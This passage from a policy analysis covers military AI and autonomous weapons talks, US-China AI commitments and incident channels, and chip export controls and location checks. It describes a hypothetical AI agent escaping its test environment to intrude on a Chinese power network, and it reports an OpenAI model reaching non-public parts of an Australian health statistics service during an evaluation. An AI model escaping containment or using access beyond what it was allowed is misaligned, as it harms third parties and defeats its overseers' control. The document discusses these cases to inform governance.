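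The draft gave no figures for these limits. In the example, a civilian car 60 kilometres from the search area, travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, could reach it within the first hour. An operator who saw an empty area at launch may therefore know little about it when the drone attacks. A campaigner could call this too little control, while an officer could reply that a human chose the target type, the area and the time limit.

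Governments also disagree about the wording. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". In March 2026 the United States objected to the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Russia accepts that humans should keep control but wants each state to decide how. Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that control need not be constant or direct at every phase of a weapon's use.

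The final report was weaker than the draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The final report dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Brazil complained that it also dropped the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

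The remaining ban mostly repeats existing law, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already illegal to use. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants a broader ban that covers all unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people. Under its proposal, an army might still be allowed to use the drone in the example to hunt tanks, subject to restrictions, but not soldiers.

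### The Seventh Review Conference

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Seven countries (Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed such negotiations before the review conference, which opened on 16 November. Khaama Press reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy use of drones, supported a binding protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

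The majority is larger at the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members and decides by vote. In October 2026 its disarmament committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a milder resolution, which arranged consultations in New York, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. These votes show how isolated the opponents are, but Assembly resolutions on disarmament are not binding.

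The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions the main military powers had set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a place for discussion. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Israel stressed that the group's report did not settle what form an agreement should take.

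China said it supported continuing to develop rules by consensus, but did not say whether they should be binding. It abstained in the October vote. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China loses little by being ambiguous while Russia and the United States are blocking binding rules.

On the first day of the conference, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and civil society groups take part in the debate. Without an agreed agenda, the delegates spent much of the week in closed informal meetings. On the last night they had to leave the main hall so that technicians could prepare it for the opening of the world chess championship.

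Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* describes a draft from that night that proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". The protocol would mostly have set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, with further rules possible later. One diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, suggested other countries were behind Russia. Under a consensus rule, a reluctant government can stay quiet while another objects, so it is hard to know how many governments would have accepted the draft if Russia had.

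The delegates reached a compromise after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the mandate uses "develop".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the result was a "significant achievement" and that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", though it goes further than the 2023 mandate, which was limited to elements. The parties have not settled the question that divided them in 2021, and any of them can block the outcome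 in 2028.

### Why compliance is hard to check

The December 2025 draft contained no inspections. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons and investigate its own incidents.

Inspectors would have a hard job even if states admitted them. The drone in the example has the same body, camera, processor and explosive whether or not it waits for approval. Only a software setting differs, and the owner can change it in moments, on thousands of drones at once if they all accept updates. An inspector who finds the approval setting switched on today cannot know whether it will still be on tomorrow. American inspectors could tell Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads, but a drone gives no comparable sign of its setting.

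An inspector could learn more by reading the software, if the owner proved that every drone ran the version inspected. Governments have good reasons to refuse this access. For example, an enemy who learns from the code how a drone recognises a tank may also learn how to disguise one. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

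The facts are not much easier to establish after an attack. A strike that a human approved can leave the same wreckage as one that nobody approved. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved. If a drone hits a moving vehicle despite radio jamming, it may have chosen the target itself, a person may have picked the vehicle before the radio link failed, or a person may have been steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

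Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict behaviour when they cannot easily limit capabilities. This is difficult with a rule on human control, because the rule concerns the decision behind an attack. Outsiders can often see the attack's effects, but the decision is harder to observe.

The expert group's definition avoids part of the difficulty, because an inspector would not need to know which setting the drone was using. But inspectors would have to decide whether to count drones that could become autonomous after a software update. Many remotely piloted drones already have a camera and enough computing power to run target-recognition software, so counting them all would bring much of a modern army's drone fleet under the rules. If inspectors counted only drones with the software installed, they would have to inspect the software.

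Secure records of each attack would help investigators check who approved it and what the weapon detected, but the state that used the weapon would hold the records and could withhold them. The September report dropped traceability and the legal review of modified weapons, two measures that might have made later checks easier. The voluntary exchanges the United States favours could build some confidence but would not reveal a violation that a government wanted to hide.

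### The military case and the reply

Armed forces have practical reasons to want autonomy. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs approval for each attack may then be useless. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to fire back. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and that existing law already covers them. India warns against stigmatising new technologies and points out that states face different security threats. Nobody could reliably check a ban, so a state that obeyed it might end up fighting one that had not.

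The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots propose to ban some autonomous weapons and allow others, such as a ship's missile defences, under restrictions. They object most strongly to weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, because the user may not know what, when or where the weapon will strike. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Software may recognise the shape of a tank fairly well, but it is much harder to judge whether a person with a rifle is fighting, surrendering or guarding a farm.

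Campaigners also worry that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful deaths. The UN human rights office says autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

There is little public evidence on whether autonomous weapons harm fewer civilians, and the answer probably varies with the target and the surroundings, such as a warship at sea or fighters in a city. The jamming argument is harder to answer, because it applies to small attack drones as well as to missile defences. A rule that allowed autonomous attacks on military vehicles but not on people would keep part of the military benefit, though armies that use drones heavily against infantry would still lose some capability.

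### Leaving the consensus forum

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks. After talks under the same convention produced only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which ended in a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty. The UN General Assembly could also open negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

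Human Rights Watch recommended an independent process after the 2021 failure, but at the September 2026 meeting some supporters of binding rules wanted to keep the talks within the convention. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, cautioned against moving them. South Korea feared a second forum would fragment the work. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective unless the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons joined. Brazil still preferred the convention, but said its goal of a binding protocol could not be put off indefinitely.

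Panama raised the possibility of using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one, but they would presumably still need consensus to adopt a protocol.

The landmine treaty influenced some countries that stayed outside it. The United States, for example, sharply restricted its use of mines for many years. Stigma helped the treaty, because anyone can recognise a landmine and mines keep injuring civilians long after a war. It also helped that members could count and destroy their stockpiles. These advantages would be weaker for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because outsiders often cannot tell an autonomous strike from an ordinary drone strike.

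The landmine treaty has also lost members where the military threat grew. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave in 2025, citing the danger from Russia, which has never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, because armies are adopting these weapons during a major war in Europe.

Members of a separate treaty could still agree on a definition, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and refuse to make or export them. That might slow the spread of these weapons to smaller armies and armed groups, although it would not restrain Russia or the United States. States would give up little by preparing such a treaty while the Geneva group works towards 2028, and the prospect of one might make the military powers more willing to compromise.

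## Political commitments on human control, incident alerts and red lines

While the Geneva talks continued, governments were making promises about AI more quickly elsewhere. These promises include no inspections, and most are not legally binding. Some are statements that humans will keep control of certain decisions. Others are confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notifications, which reduce misunderstanding without limiting any capability. The United States and China made commitments of both kinds in 2026, but the two governments describe them differently and have published little about how they would work.

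### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

The promise is narrow because it only requires a human to make the decision. Suppose an AI system that analyses radar and satellite data wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide orders retaliation. The government would still have kept its promise. A rule that dealt with this danger would also have to cover early-warning systems, which are among the last things either country would show the other.

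The United States had launched a broader initiative in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it make a non-binding commitment to review whether new systems are lawful, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train operators, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause when it revised the text later that year.

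As of November 2024, the State Department listed 58 endorsers of the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia and India are not on the list. The declaration may improve practice among American allies, but it does little about the rivalry that worries people most. American interest in such texts has also faded. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

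China supports international rules in general terms. In November 2026, it and the Netherlands issued a joint statement backing a United Nations role in governing military AI, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May. An essay from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

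Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the two countries' trade talks, held a first session on AI just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported both in a few sentences. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet was not much more detailed and did not define "incident".

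CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The two militaries already meet each year to review how well they have followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

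Trump did not want the dialogue to lead to restrictions. CBS News quotes him saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up its AI to China while it was ahead. On the day he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue but warned against drifting towards "global governance".

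Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the exchanges on testing or human judgment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

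Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI.

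### One agreement in two wordings

Bessent's wording varied within one interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

The difference is large in practice. The drone from the previous section searches an area for tanks and attacks the first one it recognises. If a general orders an offensive and sends out a thousand of these drones, a human has launched the operation, so Bessent's second version permits everything that follows. The first version would also require human involvement in each drone's choice of target. Volny's Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the same question of whether a commander must confirm every attack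 or only the operation as a whole.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Volny observes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems. Xi had used almost the same words about AI in general at the White House in September, so the Chinese text is not evidence that anything new happened in Shenzhen.

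| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human involved | AI always remains under human control |

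China may have accepted the military point in private but preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific commitment. Either way, an American official who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would have no Chinese text to cite. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

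The two sides have not fully agreed on what to call the technology either. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but continued to use "artificial intelligence". The difference is mostly a matter of courtesy, but a rule on "super intelligence" could exclude simple target-recognition software that a rule on AI would cover.

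It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two governments had set it for 27 November and that their teams were working out the agenda and participant list. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a meeting or a result.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose that at ten o'clock on a Friday night in Washington, an AI agent being tested by an American company escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese electricity supplier's network. It copies files but does not cut the power. Chinese engineers notice the intrusion three hours later and trace it to a data centre in Virginia. Three hours after that, the company discovers what its agent has done.

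Part of this has already happened to a third country. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The magazine Information Age reported that the Australian government heard about the breach only in September.

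The first uncertainty is whether the American government would have to send an alert at all. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, and Stan reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security. Six hours in, nobody knows whether the agent has only copied files or also left behind software that could cause a blackout. If an alert is required only once damage is proven, it will come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. If every intrusion requires one, officials may receive so many alerts that they stop reading them closely.

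A threshold would also have to specify which government an incident belongs to. EconoTimes describes alerts about a government's own models, which fits an agent running inside an American laboratory but fits less well if criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital. China might learn of the attack after the United States does, and could reasonably deny that the model was still its own.

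An alert also needs a sender and a receiver. The American government can warn China only after the company has told it, and by then it is Saturday afternoon in Beijing. Public descriptions of the channel do not mention companies. Neither government has said who would staff the channel at weekends, or whether the Treasury and He Lifeng's office, which negotiate tariffs, would pass an alert on to the military. Even a working telephone line may not help. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to its defence minister.

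Placing the dialogue under the trade talks helps because Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, but it also ties the dialogue to a relationship that may deteriorate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China was already threatening countermeasures over chips, and the current trade truce expires in January.

Disclosure is the hardest part of the example. A minimal American message would say that an AI agent caused the intrusion, no official ordered it, and the company has shut the agent down. China would have little reason to believe this, since a government caught spying could send the same message. The Americans could make it more credible by listing the addresses the agent used and when it was active, which Chinese engineers could compare with their own logs. An accurate list would show only that the Americans knew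 about the intrusion, not that it was an accident.

The agent's full logs would be better evidence, but they would also reveal how it got in, which other networks it had tried and how capable the company's unreleased model was. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security in their work on inspections, and it arises here even though there are no inspectors. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the two countries start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. That seems sensible for routine exchanges, but it would not clear up a case like this one.

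Christopher LaRoche fears that the United States and China might mistake a technical accident for an attack, because they haven't agreed on when to notify each other or how to respond. In the example, China knows about the intrusion three hours before the company does. If Chinese officials use the channel during that time to ask what is happening, the Americans can only reply that they don't know, which may sound like a lie.

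### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters rather than voice calls because written messages left less room for mistranslation and gave leaders time to think.

The 1963 hotline agreement reserved the link for emergencies without defining one, and did not require either side to disclose anything. Its annex, however, specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio circuit through Tangier, and the supply of teleprinters and coding machines. Each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the line every hour.

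The hotline's value became clear during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. The Soviet navy was nearby and could watch the aircraft. A cyber intrusion is harder to explain in this way because the other side can't easily see its purpose.

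Rules about when to send a warning came later. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also promised to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create such a risk. In 1986, Soviet officials acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Governments then negotiated a convention that lists what a country must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident.

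The US-China channel might develop in the same order. A line staffed around the clock would be useful on its own, and negotiators could add triggers and a reporting form later. But as far as the public record shows, the two governments have not yet settled the practical matters that the 1963 annex covered in a few pages.

### Red lines, the Security Council and the Manchester Compact

Other proposals would bring in more countries. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and senior AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviors and uses to prohibit, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included giving AI command of nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down. They did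 not settle on a final list.

Governments are about to miss that deadline. The nuclear promise of 2024 comes closest to one of the suggested lines, but it predates the call, covers only two countries and has no enforcement. The lines would need very different checks. A company could test whether a model can copy itself, but a rival government would have to trust the results or run its own tests. To check for mass surveillance, inspectors would need to look at what a government does to its own citizens, which few governments would permit.

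The UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025 and took it up again in September 2026. It can impose binding duties on every country, so it has more legal power than any other body in this section. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution. At the 2025 debate, Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI, and he took a similar position a year later when the US-China dialogue began.

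Britain hopes to get further through the G20, a group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks would go beyond anything Washington and Beijing have announced, but Britain has not said who would carry them out. The G20 works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI.

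### Whether unverified promises help

A promise without inspections is quick to make and reveals no secrets, so governments that trust each other too little for anything else can still make one. Whether they keep it depends largely on what they would gain by breaking it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the risk of losing a reward deters a state from cheating. If nothing would reveal a breach, that risk disappears, and the state keeps its word only if cheating would not be worthwhile anyway.

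Human control over a nuclear launch probably meets that condition, because few leaders would want to hand the decision to a machine, whatever their rivals do. Battlefield AI is different because speed can win engagements. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. Liao also said that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. A commander who approves every recommendation within two seconds would arguably satisfy the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it.

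The best precedent for unverified restraint dates from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of deployment without a treaty or inspections. Later American governments complained that Russia had not fully carried out its promised cuts, but they could not prove it without inspections. Even so, both countries were probably safer than if they had waited for a treaty. But both wanted to get rid of many of these weapons as the Soviet Union was falling apart, whereas neither the United States nor China wants less military AI.

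Declarations can also lose their force through repetition. The Shenzhen declaration affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles two years later. Russia endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, invaded Ukraine the next month and then made nuclear threats. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the latest repetition but said "we need much more than rhetoric". His remark about nuclear weapons applies at least as well to the promises on AI, which have no treaties behind them.

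Critics go further and argue that voluntary commitments delay binding ones. A government that has signed a declaration can tell voters it has acted, and diplomats have limited time. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons made this complaint about the Political Declaration, and the United States favoured voluntary measures in Geneva while opposing treaty negotiations. Britain may be another example. A parliamentary committee requested a dedicated British AI law in September, and Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

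Delay matters, though, only if a binding limit is possible. That is plausible for a British law, which Parliament could pass on its own. It is much less plausible between Washington and Beijing, since Trump has rejected slowing down and China has never agreed to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. An incident channel is unlikely to displace a treaty between them, because neither government is trying to negotiate one.

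The channel is also the easiest of these commitments to improve. The two governments could name the offices on duty, agree on a short list of incidents that always require a warning, and send each other test messages without giving up any chips or admitting inspectors. Trump and Xi could settle some of this at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

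## American chip export controls and chip location checks

American export controls on AI chips are meant to work without China's cooperation, unlike the promises the two governments exchanged in 2026. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to limit China's computing power by blocking sales of the best chips and the machines that make them. China makes no declarations and admits no inspectors, and its companies benefit from any gaps they find in the rules. The sellers, their customers in other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, therefore have to do the checking.

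### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using ASML's lithography machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, without which it would spend much of its time waiting for data. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative supplier of this step at a similar scale. A country that loses access to any of these steps will struggle to make leading AI chips, even if it has good designers.

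Most of this work happens outside the United States, but Washington claims authority over it through export rules. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that these rules cover certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or equipment, and others that contain enough American parts. TSMC uses American tools and software, so a chip it makes for a Chinese customer can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. To restrict ASML's exports, Washington has relied mostly on the Dutch government, which has never let the company ship its most advanced machines to China.

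### Each rule and the way round it

The first controls, summarised in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. They restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link-speed limit with one on "performance density", or computing power per area of silicon. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes that the update also extended licensing to 43 countries, because chips were reaching China through intermediaries. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 more organisations, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau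 of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

Chinese companies could still rent access to chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as new data centres there sold computing time to China. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

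The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets chip rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports.

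That is a low limit. In 100 days at that speed, 750 such chips could carry out about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of what 10,000 could do. Satellites may miss even the larger cluster, so BIS will have to find tenants with 750 chips through company records. The rule puts pressure on data centres to supply those records, because if an operator cannot or will not say enough about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. Operators also can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several buildings, because BIS counts linked data centres as one.

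Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

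The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is shaky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act to give it power over rented computing. Congress never passed it. BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

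### The H200 and the bills in Congress

President Trump loosened one control before tightening the others. In December 2025 he announced that approved Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, one generation behind its Blackwell chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the main conditions: exports to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the country.

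US officials approved far more chips than China received. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) cites House committee records showing approvals for 879,868 advanced chips, including H200s and AMD processors, between December 2025 and May 2026. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. China allowed the first deliveries in August, but in November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

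Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. It had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of these chips in the previous quarter. The announcement came during a scandal over chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the board.

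The scandal helped three bills in Congress. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, which might repair the legal weakness of the November rule.
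- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking tools, including those from ASML, after a period of negotiation with allies.

None of them is law yet. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, and the White House can lobby for changes before the final text appears.

### How many chips China has

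Smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country through a shell company, relabel them and ship them on to China. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be some 33,000 chips, or 130,000 a year. This is close to the think tank's middle estimate, but the wide range around that estimate better reflects how uncertain the total is.

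Chinese owners hold about 5.5 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, according to the Epoch AI inventory that Koopmanschap and Barten use. An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2025, put the American share of computing power in large AI clusters at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent, but it covered at most a fifth of the world's total. Both figures could understate what Chinese companies can use, because they may miss smuggled chips and they attribute a cluster that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia to Malaysia or to the cluster's owner.

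China's own production is growing from a low base. A senior American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chips in 2026. The first number came from a government defending its controls and the second was only a plan, so actual output may differ from both. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. Scarce imports make that easier to achieve, and Chinese companies may still have fewer chips than they want.

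### Locating a chip by signal delay

Once a chip has left the factory, the exporter may not know where it is. Satellite positioning does not solve this, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, because the signals often cannot get through data centre walls and a cheater can fake them with about $200 of equipment. The paper recommends locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message.

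A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and notes how long the exchange took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

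A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres by fibre. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner has registered the chip at a data centre in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

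A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a congested network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the location using servers in several cities. Each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. IAPS puts the method's precision at between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. This is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a data centre in northern Thailand, a few hundred kilometres from the Chinese border, would need a server nearby.

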